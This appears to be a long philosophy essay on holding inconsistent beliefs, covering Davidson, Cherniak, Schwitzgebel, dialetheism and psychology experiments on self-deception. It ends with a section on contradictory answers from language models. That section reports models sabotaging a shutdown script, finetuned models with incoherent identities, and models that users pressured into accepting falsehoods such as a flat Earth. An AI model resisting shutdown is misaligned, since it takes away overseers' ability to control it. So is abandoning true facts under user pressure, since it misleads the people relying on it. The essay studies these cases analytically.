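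Lai compares Anna with someone who writes a book of only two sentences. If he clearly remembers both sentences and his reasons for them, Lai says, it would be absurd for him to add that one of them is false. It would be, but the reason is that the chance of a mistake in two such sentences is only about 2 per cent. Cherniak (1983) had already observed in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* that admitting an error becomes more reasonable as the number of beliefs grows. He explained that people have so many beliefs, stored in so many different places, that some of them probably conflict already, and one more inconsistency does little harm. This may be true of everything a person believes, but Anna should expect mistakes among her 200 dates even if they are all consistent with one another.

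Lai considers the reply that there might be evidence against her claims that Anna hasn't seen. He thinks this leads to scepticism, because if we had to allow for the possibility that a very skilled thief had just emptied the next room, we couldn't reasonably believe that there was still furniture in it. But Anna's doubts don't make her stop believing any of her dates, and her doubts come from corrections that readers have actually sent her. Fragmented memory doesn't explain her case, because it explains why people overlook things and she hasn't overlooked anything.

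### Some inferences, but not all

Anna knows where her inconsistency lies, but most inconsistencies are much harder to find. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that a person can have beliefs without finding every inconsistency among them. He rejected two extreme theories. On the first, a person believes whatever she would assent to, and doesn't have to draw any conclusions from it. We could then predict almost nothing about what she will do from her beliefs. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". She runs to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he expected her to put together a few simple beliefs about smoke, fire and photographs.

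At the other extreme, a believer draws every conclusion that would help her get what she wants, and removes every inconsistency. No finite creature could do this. When Cherniak wrote, nobody knew whether the accepted axioms of arithmetic implied Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Many people badly wanted to know, but nobody would have said that their failure to find out meant they didn't believe the axioms.

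Even checking one's beliefs for consistency is too much to ask. One way to check is with a truth table, which has a row for each possible combination of true and false among the simple statements in a set of beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true together in at least one row. Two independent statements need four rows, ten need 1,024, and each further statement doubles the number. In a 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, the same philosopher imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for twenty billion years, the estimated age of the universe at the time, it could not finish the table for 138 independent statements, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows.

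Programs that use more efficient methods than truth tables can often check much larger sets of statements for consistency. But some sets are too hard even for those programs, and people have to do the checking with a short-term memory that, according to Cherniak, holds only about six items at a time. He added that it would be irrational even to try for perfect consistency, since nearly everyone has more worthwhile things to do.

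He therefore proposed a weaker condition. A believer must make *some, but not necessarily all*, of the sound inferences that seem useful given what she believes and wants, and must remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise. Someone who lives below a dam and believes both that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining might overlook the danger once. But if she never drew conclusions of this kind, we would have no reason to say that she believed either thing. A believer must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given her beliefs. Otherwise we could attribute any beliefs we liked to a creature that behaved at random, because it would eventually do something that fitted them.

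Dennett had asked how anyone could choose a standard below perfection without being arbitrary. Cherniak answered that psychology can guide the choice. We expect people to make easy inferences more often than hard ones, and to combine beliefs they are currently thinking about. If a man is thinking both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing the trumpet, he can hardly fail to see that the landlord will be angry.

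People miss a connection much more easily when the beliefs don't come to mind together. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould leaves clear spots in a dish of bacteria, and that bacteria aren't growing in a clear spot. Yet they didn't consider that the mould might be releasing something that stopped the bacteria from growing. Cherniak thought they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory. His standard is still vague, as he admitted. A believer can fail to make any particular inference, except perhaps the most obvious ones.

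Cherniak objected that Davidson asked for only "a large degree" of consistency but in practice required complete consistency. He cited Davidson's remark that it is hard to say what could convince us that someone preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. The objection is less fair to Davidson's later essays, which treat coherence as a matter of degree. On beliefs, at least, the two philosophers hold similar views.

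Cherniak and Davidson differ more over believing "*p* and not-*p*". On Cherniak's model, a person can keep a belief and its negation in long-term memory for years without considering them together. But nobody can think "*p* and not-*p*" without having both halves in short-term memory, which is where people notice conflicts. This explains why we hardly ever meet anyone who believes a plain contradiction. Cherniak's model makes such a belief very unlikely, whereas Davidson thought we could never have good enough grounds for attributing one.

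The limits of the human mind do little to excuse D's inconsistency. He needs only a two-row truth table to check "I am bald" against "I am not bald". If he never compares the two beliefs, the reason isn't a lack of time or intelligence, so we still need to explain what keeps them apart. An account based on minimal rationality doesn't need to divide the mind when an inconsistency is hard to find, but Cherniak himself explains why people miss easy ones by the way they divide up their memories.

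### Neither believing nor disbelieving

We could also keep a strict demand for coherence and say that people like D lack one or both of the beliefs. Schwitzgebel takes this view of Ben, who he thinks neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that the bridge is closed. He had called this state in-between belief in *In Between (2001)*. Another of his examples is Kaipeng, a Stoic who is completely convinced by the arguments that death is not bad. But he trembles on the battlefield, and duty is not his only reason for taking trouble to avoid death.

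In-between belief is different from being unsure. Someone who was only half sure that the bridge was closed might phone to check or leave home early. Ben does neither, and he shows no hesitation at breakfast or on the road. A single degree of confidence can't describe this pattern. Darrell Rowbottom suggested that people like Ben have a degree of belief that changes with their surroundings. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to describe a person's general attitude. When Juliet, the professor with biased reactions to her black students, is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, it is unclear which of her shifting degrees of belief she has.

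Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares beliefs with personality traits. People can be more or less extraverted, and someone may be lively at parties and shy at work. But nobody can fit the whole pattern of both an extravert and an introvert at the same time. He thinks the same is true of believing *p* and believing not-*p*.

He contrasts this with the view that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in one's mind, ready for use. On that view, a mind can easily hold contradictory beliefs, since nothing prevents it from storing both "*p*" and "not-*p*". Eric Mandelbaum, who holds a view of this kind, thinks that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will believe it even after rejecting it as obviously false, because you have stored it and it has begun to influence your thinking. You will also still believe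 that dogs are not made of paper. Most people would say that you never believed dogs were made of paper, so storing a representation seems not to be enough for belief.

If Schwitzgebel is right, Davidson was wrong to think that someone can believe *p* and also believe not-*p*, so long as they don't believe the conjunction, because nobody can fully believe both. We then have no contradiction to attribute to D, and no need to divide his mind to explain one.

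The mind may still turn out to be divided, even if its contradictory states aren't beliefs. Schwitzgebel concedes that there could be good grounds for saying that someone has contradictory *representations*, perhaps in different subsystems, though he denies that these are beliefs. Suppose D has a representation of himself as bald, which makes him fuss about the lighting, and another of himself as not bald, which the fussing protects. We would still want to know how the first can produce the second without correcting it. Davidson was trying to answer that question, and calling the states representations instead of beliefs doesn't answer it.

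The in-between view also allows Anna to hold all her beliefs. She will defend any of her dates against a critic and rely on it in her next article, and she will keep a file for readers' corrections because she is sure some will come. These habits don't conflict, so she can fit the patterns for all 201 beliefs at once. D seems to have inconsistent dispositions, whereas Anna's dispositions are compatible even though the claims she believes can't all be true.

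### Accepting a contradiction

Anna stops short of believing a contradiction, but some philosophers think that some contradictions are true. This view is called *dialetheism*, and its best-known defender is Graham Priest. His favourite example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it is not true, because that is what it says. But if it is not true, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Most logicians try to find a fault in this reasoning, but Priest accepts it and concludes that the sentence is both true and not true. He avoids having to believe everything else by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every other claim.

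Johnston notes that if dialetheism is correct, some inconsistent beliefs are straightforwardly rational, because they are all true. Whether or not it is correct, Priest seems to do what Davidson said nobody could. He believes something of the form "*p* and not-*p*", and as a professional logician he certainly appreciates that it has that form. He has thought about both halves together for decades and still believes both.

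We have to reconstruct Davidson's probable reply from what he says about D. He might have said that Priest's "not" doesn't mean what ours does, just as he would look for another reading of D's words if D announced that he was and was not bald. Quine replied similarly to unorthodox logicians in 1970, saying that someone who tries to deny the law against contradictions only changes the subject. Davidson might also have said that Priest believes a certain theory is the best one available and accepts the sentence as part of it, without having the contradictory belief the sentence seems to express.

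The first reply is hard to maintain by Davidson's own standards, because a person's general use of "not" is what counts, and Priest uses the word much as everyone else does. If he says a shop is not open, he doesn't expect to buy anything there. His exceptions are rare, and he gives reasons for them.

The second reply is more plausible, because very little that anyone does depends on whether the liar sentence is true. Our evidence for what Priest believes is almost entirely what he says and how he argues. But the same is true of most beliefs about logic, including the belief that no contradiction is true, and we don't usually doubt that people hold that belief.

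Davidson's argument from holism doesn't force him to make either reply. As Johnston points out, the principle of charity requires only that people be mostly consistent, so it doesn't rule out every attribution of a contradictory belief. Priest is consistent about shops, trains and nearly everything else, so an interpreter has plenty of evidence about what he means. She can also follow the argument that leads him to his contradiction, even if she thinks it contains a mistake. D's announcement about his hair is hard to take literally because he gives no such argument for it. If he did, his friends might reasonably conclude that he meant it literally.

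## Experiments on inconsistent beliefs in people

Ben, Carlos and D are characters in philosophers' examples, so their authors can simply say what they believe. Psychologists have to work it out from what real people say and do, and an answer that looks like a contradiction may be a guess, a change of mind or a misunderstanding. The psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025), suggest that a demonstration of synchronic inconsistency must meet three conditions:

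1. One person gives inconsistent answers, with no chance to learn anything new between them.
2. The answers plausibly express beliefs that she holds, rather than guesses.
3. She acknowledges the inconsistency. Otherwise she may just have misunderstood a question.

As far as they know, no earlier study had met all three conditions. Vul and Pashler's participants gave different answers when asked the same question twice, but they were only guessing. Legare and Gelman reported in 2008 that the same person may explain a disease both by microbes and by witchcraft. But that person could think, without contradiction, that microbes cause the disease and that a witch decides who catches it.

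Hypnosis provides another case that falls short of showing inconsistent beliefs. The psychologist Irving Kirsch pointed out that some hypnotized people who seem unable to bend an arm later say both that they tried to bend it and that they could have if they had really wanted to. He took these to be contradictory beliefs. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, replied that someone who has just lost a close tennis match may think that she tried to win and that she would have won if she had wanted to more. Both can be true, because people can try without trying as hard as they could.

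### Whales, mammals and hair

Sommer and Lombrozo wrote four sets of three questions. One set asks whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. A person can easily picture a whale's smooth skin, answer no to the first question, and then answer yes to the other two. Another set asks in which month officials certify the US presidential vote, on what date in 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol, and what official event was taking place there at the time. Someone may say that certification happens in December and then correctly answer that the crowd interrupted it on 6 January.

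In their first study, 500 American adults each answered one set. Some got the questions in the order above, which the researchers call *opaque* because the question about whales' hair comes before any reminder that mammals have hair. Others got them in reverse, the *transparent* order. Across the four sets, 20.5 per cent of people gave inconsistent answers in the opaque order, compared with 8 per cent in the transparent order.

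Participants could also answer "I don't know", which gave them less reason to guess. Sommer and Lombrozo never counted anyone who chose this option as inconsistent, even though a person who knows that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair should conclude that whales have hair. Participants could also be consistent but wrong. Only 27 per cent of people in the opaque order, and 39 per cent in the transparent order, gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

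Everyone then saw all three questions together with their own answers, and could say whether they wanted to change any, without having to give a new answer. In the opaque order, 23 per cent wanted to change an answer, compared with 10.7 per cent in the transparent order. People who had answered inconsistently were much more likely to want a change than the others. Of the 83 people who chose to revise, about 70 per cent picked an answer that had caused an inconsistency.

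### Ducks that don't lay eggs

People can also answer inconsistently because a later question changes how they understand an earlier one. If someone asks whether all ducks lay eggs, most of us think of different kinds of duck and say yes. If the next question is whether male ducks lay eggs, we say no, and we also agree that male ducks are ducks. These answers only look inconsistent, because we took "all ducks" to mean something like "every species of duck" and never believed that male ducks lay eggs.

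Sommer and Lombrozo used questions like these as a comparison in their second study. Each of 274 people answered one set like the whale questions and one set like the duck questions, both in the opaque order. Afterwards they could again revise their answers, but this time they had to give a reason for revising or not. Someone who revised could say that her original answer was wrong, or that she now understood the question differently. Someone who left her answers alone could say that they were inconsistent but she wasn't sure what to do about it, or that one way of reading the questions made all her answers correct.

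| | Sets like the whale questions | Sets like the duck questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% of participants | 37.7% of participants |
| Blamed their own answers | 42% of those who were inconsistent | 8% of those who were inconsistent |
| Blamed how they had read a question | 56% of those who were inconsistent | 87% of those who were inconsistent |
| Gave another reason | 2% of those who were inconsistent | 5% of those who were inconsistent |

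People who had merely misread a question rarely said they had been wrong. People who answered the whale-type questions inconsistently said so much more often, which suggests that many of them had held inconsistent beliefs. About 60 people gave inconsistent answers to these questions, and about 22 of them, or 8 per cent of everyone in the study, also wanted to revise and blamed their own answers, so they met all three conditions. Sommer and Lombrozo consider this a very cautious estimate.

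It probably is cautious, since people may blame a question to avoid admitting a mistake. But some of the 56 per cent who blamed the question may have been right. "All mammals have hair" can be heard as the looser claim that mammals have hair, just as "all ducks lay eggs" can be heard as the claim that ducks lay eggs. The questions about the Capitol are less open to this kind of misreading, because a date is hard to interpret in two ways. Some of the 22 may also have guessed despite the "I don't know" option, since a person who has guessed wrongly will also say that her answer was wrong.

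The participants also may not have had these beliefs before anyone asked. A woman who has never thought about whether whales have hair may picture a whale and form a belief on the spot, in which case she previously had only a disposition to form it. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that they mostly studied standing beliefs rather than occurrent ones, but reply that the person has the conflicting dispositions at the same time, within a few minutes and without learning anything relevant. This seems enough for synchronic inconsistency. Even if the woman formed her belief about whether whales have hair when she heard the question, she already believed that whales are mammals, and she kept both beliefs until she saw her answers side by side.

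### Inconsistency as the normal condition

In 2023, Sommer and two colleagues proposed that we should expect people to have inconsistent beliefs because, as Cherniak showed, nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency. Philosophers and psychologists have usually treated consistency as normal and looked for a special cause of inconsistency, such as a painful thought or a divided memory. Sommer and colleagues instead set out to explain how people manage to be as consistent as they are. They propose that people compare only those beliefs that are *accessible* (easy to bring to mind) at the same time.

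This accounts for both the effect of order and the revisions. In the transparent order, a person reaches the question about whales' hair just after saying that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, so she is less likely to say no. In the opaque order, nothing reminds her of those beliefs, but she can see the conflict when all three answers appear together.

Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that inconsistency requires neither a motive nor fragments. They don't deny that motives matter in some cases, but nobody has much to gain from thinking that whales are hairless. They argue that if we sort beliefs into fragments by topic, beliefs about whales, mammals and hair should be in the same fragment, where the person would have made them consistent. If we instead give each belief its own fragment, the fragments no longer explain anything.

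A fragment theorist could reply that fragments needn't follow topics. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's stores depend more on where a person learned something than on its topic. Someone might have learned at school that all mammals have hair but got her picture of a whale from a film. Elga and Rayo's access tables don't group beliefs by topic either. One row could be for a person wondering about whales' skin and another for a person thinking about what makes something a mammal. Sommer and Lombrozo admit that theories of fragments may not yet make definite predictions about their questions.

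Bendaña and Mandelbaum could also accept that all three beliefs are in one store, because none is the explicit negation of another. But then the boundaries between stores wouldn't explain why the person failed to notice the conflict, and accessibility would have to explain it.

The order of the questions can't decide between the two accounts, because a theory of fragments is partly about what people can access and when. A better test might be to teach people three unfamiliar facts, either all in one room or each in a different room. If separate stores matter, people who learned the facts in different rooms should contradict themselves more often, even if they remember each fact as well as the one-room group does.

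### Hearing one's own voice

Someone who changes her mind about whales as soon as she sees her answers is very different from Carlos, who already knows what his evidence suggests and doesn't want to believe it. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) made the best-known attempt to find inconsistent beliefs with a motive behind them. They counted someone as self-deceived only if she held two contradictory beliefs at once, was unaware of one of them, and had a motive for being unaware of it.

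People often dislike recordings of their own voice, and Gur and Sackeim relied on this in their experiment. Sixty undergraduates listened to recorded voices and said whose they were, while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Gur recalled on the radio programme Radiolab (2014) that they also measured heart rate and blood pressure. When students failed to recognize their own voice, their bodies often reacted as if they had recognized it. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these students believed the voice was not theirs but also believed, without being aware of it, that it was.

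In a second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, the researchers tried to change the motive by first giving each student an experience of success or failure. They expected that students would avoid recognizing themselves after a failure. Students who had failed did make more mistakes about their own voices, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

This experiment gives some reason to think that motives affected the mistakes, but it doesn't show that anyone had a second belief. Mele argues that a person's body may react to a sound before she forms any belief about it, or without her forming one. Such a reaction might need less information than a belief does. The psychologists Gibbins and Douglas (1985) also got nearly the same results with voices that were not the listener's own. They argue in *Voice recognition and self-deception* that the conflict between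 what people say and how their skin reacts therefore needn't involve self-deception. According to Mele, the voices in these experiments belonged to people the listeners knew, so perhaps the skin was responding to familiarity. A person can consistently believe that a voice is familiar and that it isn't hers.

Sackeim and Gur replied to Mele that if physiological signs can't be evidence of belief, nobody could test for a belief that a person is unaware of having. They added that lie detection has used such signs for decades. Mele answered that he objected only to the inference they had drawn from their physiological evidence, not to such evidence in general. He seems to be right. A lie-detector examiner looks for signs of stress, and can assume that anyone who is lying knows the truth. We can't assume this about someone who sincerely says that a voice isn't hers, because we are trying to find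 out whether she knows the truth.

A newer experiment has a similar problem. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* reports that people sweated most when they deceived someone, least when they told the truth, and an intermediate amount when they weren't sure how well they had done. The researchers think the intermediate response is an unconscious trace of deception, but mild doubt could also make a person sweat a little.

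Better evidence might come from something the person does deliberately. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe a man who, after a stroke in the right half of his brain, seemed unaware of anything on his left. The experimenters asked him whether a target was present. When there was no target, he searched for a while and then hesitantly said no. When there was one on his left, he also said no, but much faster, about as fast as he said yes to targets on his right. He seems to have stopped searching because he had found the target, and then denied that it was there.

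Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that this one response expressed two contradictory propositions, one through its speed and the other through its words. The speed is stronger evidence than sweating, since the information about the target affected how long he chose to look. But something in his brain could have ended the search without his believing that there was a target. He may also have had no motive for denying it. He was one patient with a serious brain injury, and his case provides little evidence about self-deception in people without such an injury.

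### Cheating on a medical test

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports another experiment, in which people produced favourable evidence about their own health and then mostly denied having done so. Before and after exercise, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. Before the second trial, the researchers told them that there were two types of heart, one of which went with a longer and healthier life. Some students heard that people with the healthy type tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the others heard that they tolerate it worse.

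None of this was true, but most students' tolerance changed in the direction that would indicate a healthy heart. Exercise can't explain the change, because both groups exercised and their tolerance changed in opposite directions. Holding an arm in cold water can't improve anyone's heart, so if the students were trying to influence the result, they were trying to get good news rather than to improve their health.

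The researchers then asked the students whether they had changed their time on purpose. PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 of the 38 said no and 9 said yes, though many of the 9 admitted it only indirectly, saying the water had changed temperature. About 60 per cent of those who denied it thought they had a healthy heart, compared with about 20 per cent of those who admitted it. This is what we would expect if the deniers believed their own fake evidence. But 20 per cent of nine people is only about two, so the comparison is not very reliable.

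Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but unconsciously believed they had. Mele grants that they tried to change it and that their denials were sincere. He thinks their hope of a healthy heart was enough to cause both the attempt and the denials, without the unconscious belief. People often don't know why they are doing something. For example, a woman may go to law school because she wants her parents to love her, while thinking she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. We can explain why she enrolled without supposing that she also has a true belief about her motives.

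Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that this explanation attributes too much to a motive. A bias normally affects how someone interprets evidence, but these students were producing the evidence. They think a student could do this only if something in her registered both how long she would naturally have kept her arm in the water and how long she needed to keep it there to get the good news.

They therefore divide the student into two mechanisms, one that chooses actions and another that draws conclusions from them. In a simplified form of their model, the value of keeping one's arm in the water for *x* seconds is

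value(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + λ × (sum over each type of heart of *v*(type) × prob(type given *x*)).

Here *u*(*x*) is how pleasant or painful the water itself is, *v*(type) is how good it would feel to discover that one has that type of heart, and λ is how much such discoveries matter to the choice. Suppose λ is 1, *v* is 20 for a healthy heart and 0 for an unhealthy one, and a student thinks after 30 seconds that she is equally likely to have either type. Her expected value from the news is 10. If lasting 40 seconds would raise the probability of a healthy heart to 0.7, that value would rise to 14. She will stay in if the pain of the extra ten seconds lowers *u*(*x*) by less than 4.

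If she realized that she was staying in only to get a good result, she would learn nothing about her heart from the extra ten seconds and would be suffering for no reason. So the mechanism that interprets her action must lack at least some information about why she did it. This is a kind of partition, and unlike Davidson's, it predicts how people's behaviour will change when the rewards change. In their own experiment, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found that how much people deceived themselves about their performance in a categorization task depended on the financial incentives.

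However, the student might not have to compare two times. If every further second seems like a good sign, the cold may be easier to bear, and she can take her arm out when it becomes unbearable. She would then not know how long she would have lasted without the story about hearts. If so, she was telling the truth when she denied changing her time on purpose.

Later experiments suggest that uncertainty about one's own control matters. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women changed how long they tolerated pain when they took this as a sign of how good their skin would be in future, but their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite. The researchers' explanation is that a person divides her confidence between two causes of her behaviour, her own choice and something beyond her control, and shifts it towards whichever suits her.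 She might be 70 per cent confident that her body determined how long she lasted and 30 per cent confident that she did, which is biased but coherent.

We would then expect people to deceive themselves less when the facts leave less room for doubt. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this by having people track dots on a screen. People deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it was precise. This helps to explain why D can deceive himself more easily about whether he is bald than about the exact number of his hairs. The explanation doesn't require him to have two contradictory beliefs.

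Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that such explanations overlook how touchy self-deceivers are. They describe a doctoral student who had made no progress in about six years and announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said that she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. They suggest that she would have been more complacent if she had merely held a biased belief. But suspecting that he was right, without believing it, could have been enough to make her throw the sherry.

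### Princess Diana, dead and alive

Conspiracy theories once seemed to give clearer examples of contradictory beliefs. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, found that the more people agreed that Princess Diana had been murdered, the more they tended to agree that she had faked her own death. The researchers suggested that someone might accept both theories because both fit a broader belief, such as that the authorities can't be trusted.

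A correlation between two beliefs does not show that anyone holds both. If people rate each theory from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", and half of them answer 1 to both questions while the other half answer 3 to both, the correlation is perfect, but nobody agrees with either theory. According to Sommer and Lombrozo, van Prooijen and colleagues found in 2023 that the correlation between the two Diana theories came almost entirely from people who rejected both. These people could do so consistently if they thought that Diana had died in an accident.

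A few people may still accept two conspiracy theories that contradict each other. But some people endorse conspiracy theories to show contempt for the authorities rather than to say what they believe. And someone who suspects a cover-up might think each theory is quite likely without believing either.

### Interpreting the participants

Davidson divided the mind to explain how a person can keep two beliefs that obviously conflict. The participants who said that whales have no hair hadn't put their beliefs together, so nothing had to keep them apart. Dividing the mind would be more useful for explaining the voice and cold-water experiments, where people have something to gain by not seeing the truth. But it is much less clear that anyone in those experiments had two contradictory beliefs.

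Laboratory experiments may be a poor way to find people like Carlos. In a reply to Mele, the philosopher Christian Perring suggested that people deceive themselves on purpose mostly when they face very upsetting news, and researchers can't ethically inflict such news on volunteers. Perring thought we would learn more from everyday cases of avoidance and denial. But guesses, changes of mind and misunderstandings are harder to rule out in everyday life.

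The whale questions do support Davidson's view that people usually give up one of two conflicting beliefs once they consider them together. In the second study, when people who had answered these questions inconsistently chose to revise, 97 per cent of their revisions were towards consistency. The figures also imply that a few people thought their answers were inconsistent but left them alone because they didn't know what to do. These people resemble the author who expects mistakes in her book but can't say where they are. When three beliefs conflict, it's not always obvious which one to drop.

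The revisions are also some evidence that consistency is the participants' own standard, as Davidson claimed. Everyone saw their answers again, but those whose answers conflicted were much more likely to revise them, so the second look can't be the only reason for the revisions.

Sommer's view that inconsistency is people's normal condition need not contradict the principle of charity, because Davidson asked only that people be largely consistent. A woman who thinks that whales are hairless mammals still has plenty of sound beliefs about whales. The experiments also don't show how common inconsistency is, since Sommer and Lombrozo chose questions that they expected to provoke it.

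The researchers also had to be charitable to get their results. They gave people a way to avoid guessing and asked whether a different reading of the questions would make their answers consistent. Otherwise, they might have concluded that over a third of the people in their second study had contradictory beliefs about ducks. Both studies also included very simple questions to check that people were paying attention, and in the first study the researchers excluded 49 of the 549 people recruited for failing such a check. This was sensible, because if someone gets very simple questions wrong, it is hard to tell whether her answer about whales expresses a belief. But it means that an experiment of this kind could never discover a person whose beliefs were mostly inconsistent. Fodor and Lepore, who think such a person is possible, could object that the researchers would have excluded her answers.

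## Contradictory answers from language models

Psychologists can't ask someone the same question twenty times and expect independent answers, because she will remember what she said before. They can get independent answers from a language model by starting a new conversation each time. If those answers conflict, the reason can't be that the model learned something or changed its mind in between. But using separate conversations also makes it harder to say whether all the answers express one believer's beliefs.

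A language model is a network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a model is given the text "long explanations of AI are" and assigns "dull" a probability of 0.4, and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. A chatbot usually draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same model can therefore call long explanations dull in one conversation and fascinating in another. Its answers also depend on how a user words a question and what the user says afterwards. Its choices may also not fit the probabilities it states.

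### The same question twenty times

Researchers noticed early on that models' answers are sometimes inconsistent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's mistakes. But conflicting answers can also have innocent explanations, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. Some models that were told to work through a series of problems, but also to let themselves be shut down, sabotaged the shutdown script. The sabotage largely stopped when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, so the apparent self-preservation probably came from ambiguous instructions. Indifference can also produce conflicting answers, because a model asked which country's citizens to save must name a country even if it has no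 preference. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have an obvious answer or matter a great deal, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They put each question to each model twenty times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, separating answers only when nobody could sincerely stand behind both. They measured the spread of the answers as

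*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

where *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. If all twenty answers are compatible, *H* is 0. If one conflicts with the other nineteen, *H* is about 0.2, and if they split evenly into two groups, it is about 0.69.

The sixteen chat models in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, had an average spread of only 0.06. Individual models gave twenty compatible answers to between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions. So the models sometimes, but not often, contradicted themselves on questions where a contradiction is hard to excuse.

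Models *finetuned*, or trained further, on a narrow set of examples showed much worse contradictions. The ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position all twenty times it was asked to describe itself. A version finetuned on code with hidden security flaws gave five incompatible accounts of who it was, and its average spread over all the questions was 0.89. Another version had learned harmless facts that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Earlier researchers had reported that it took on a Hitler persona, but Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when it was asked about itself. These contradictions seem real, but some may come from general damage to the model's abilities, since the version trained on insecure code had also become worse at school mathematics.

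Other apparent inconsistencies come from the way researchers measure them. Hägele and colleagues had reported that a greater share of models' error is random as they get larger, and took this as a sign of incoherence. Graham and colleagues tested this measure on invented answers. A model that gets every question right eight times out of nine scores 1, the worst possible score, because all its errors are random, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. When they instead used the same data to count how often two answers to the same question disagreed, the largest models disagreed with themselves less often than the smallest. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, raise the related problem that a test with right answers mixes up a model's consistency with its skill at the task.

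This matters for interpreting *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent. It is one of the strongest public models of December 2026, along with Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Graham and colleagues tested none of the three, and the experiments on belief that follow did not include them either.

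A fall of this size doesn't require contradictory beliefs. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Errors in visual perception also caused nearly three quarters of the wrong answers in the exam. If a model miscounts the mugs in one picture and correctly counts them in a slightly different one, it has made a mistake about the first picture but hasn't contradicted itself.

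### Changing the wording

Small models can be very sensitive to how researchers set out a test. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports results on 2,365 school science questions under 32 arrangements, which differed in their wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, varied by 26 percentage points, mostly because of the number of examples, while that of the somewhat larger Qwen2-1.5B varied by only 2 points. Even a model with steady accuracy may get different questions right under different arrangements.

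Graham and colleagues tested how wording affects language models' answers to 20 factual questions, such as whether it is illegal to drive barefoot in the United States. They asked each question on its own, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. Each of the sixteen chat models answered every question sixty times, and its answers were compatible with one another on at least 17 of the 20 questions. The finetuned models varied much more, but mostly between answers to exactly the same wording, so chance affected their answers more than the tip or the threat did.

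### Pressure from the user

A user who keeps arguing can have a larger effect. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* whether models protect certain beliefs as people do. People readily accept that a friend has moved house, but they rarely give up the belief that the Earth is round just because they can't answer a clever argument. The researchers chose five such beliefs: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people have landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

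Researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model, adapting their tactics to its replies, until it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement. In one conversation, the user got the model to agree that they were friends and that friends must trust each other, and then insisted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner gave in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o stopped rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat when the user argued that the models couldn't personally check their scientific sources. DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 even gave up the claim that 2 + 2 = 4.

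Some of the newer models held these commitments longer, but Sokol and colleagues still found ways to reverse or suspend them. They conclude that the five beliefs were not core beliefs under these conditions, and leave open whether any of the models' other beliefs are core. Because the researchers were looking for arguments that worked, their examples show that such arguments exist, but not how often an ordinary user would find one.

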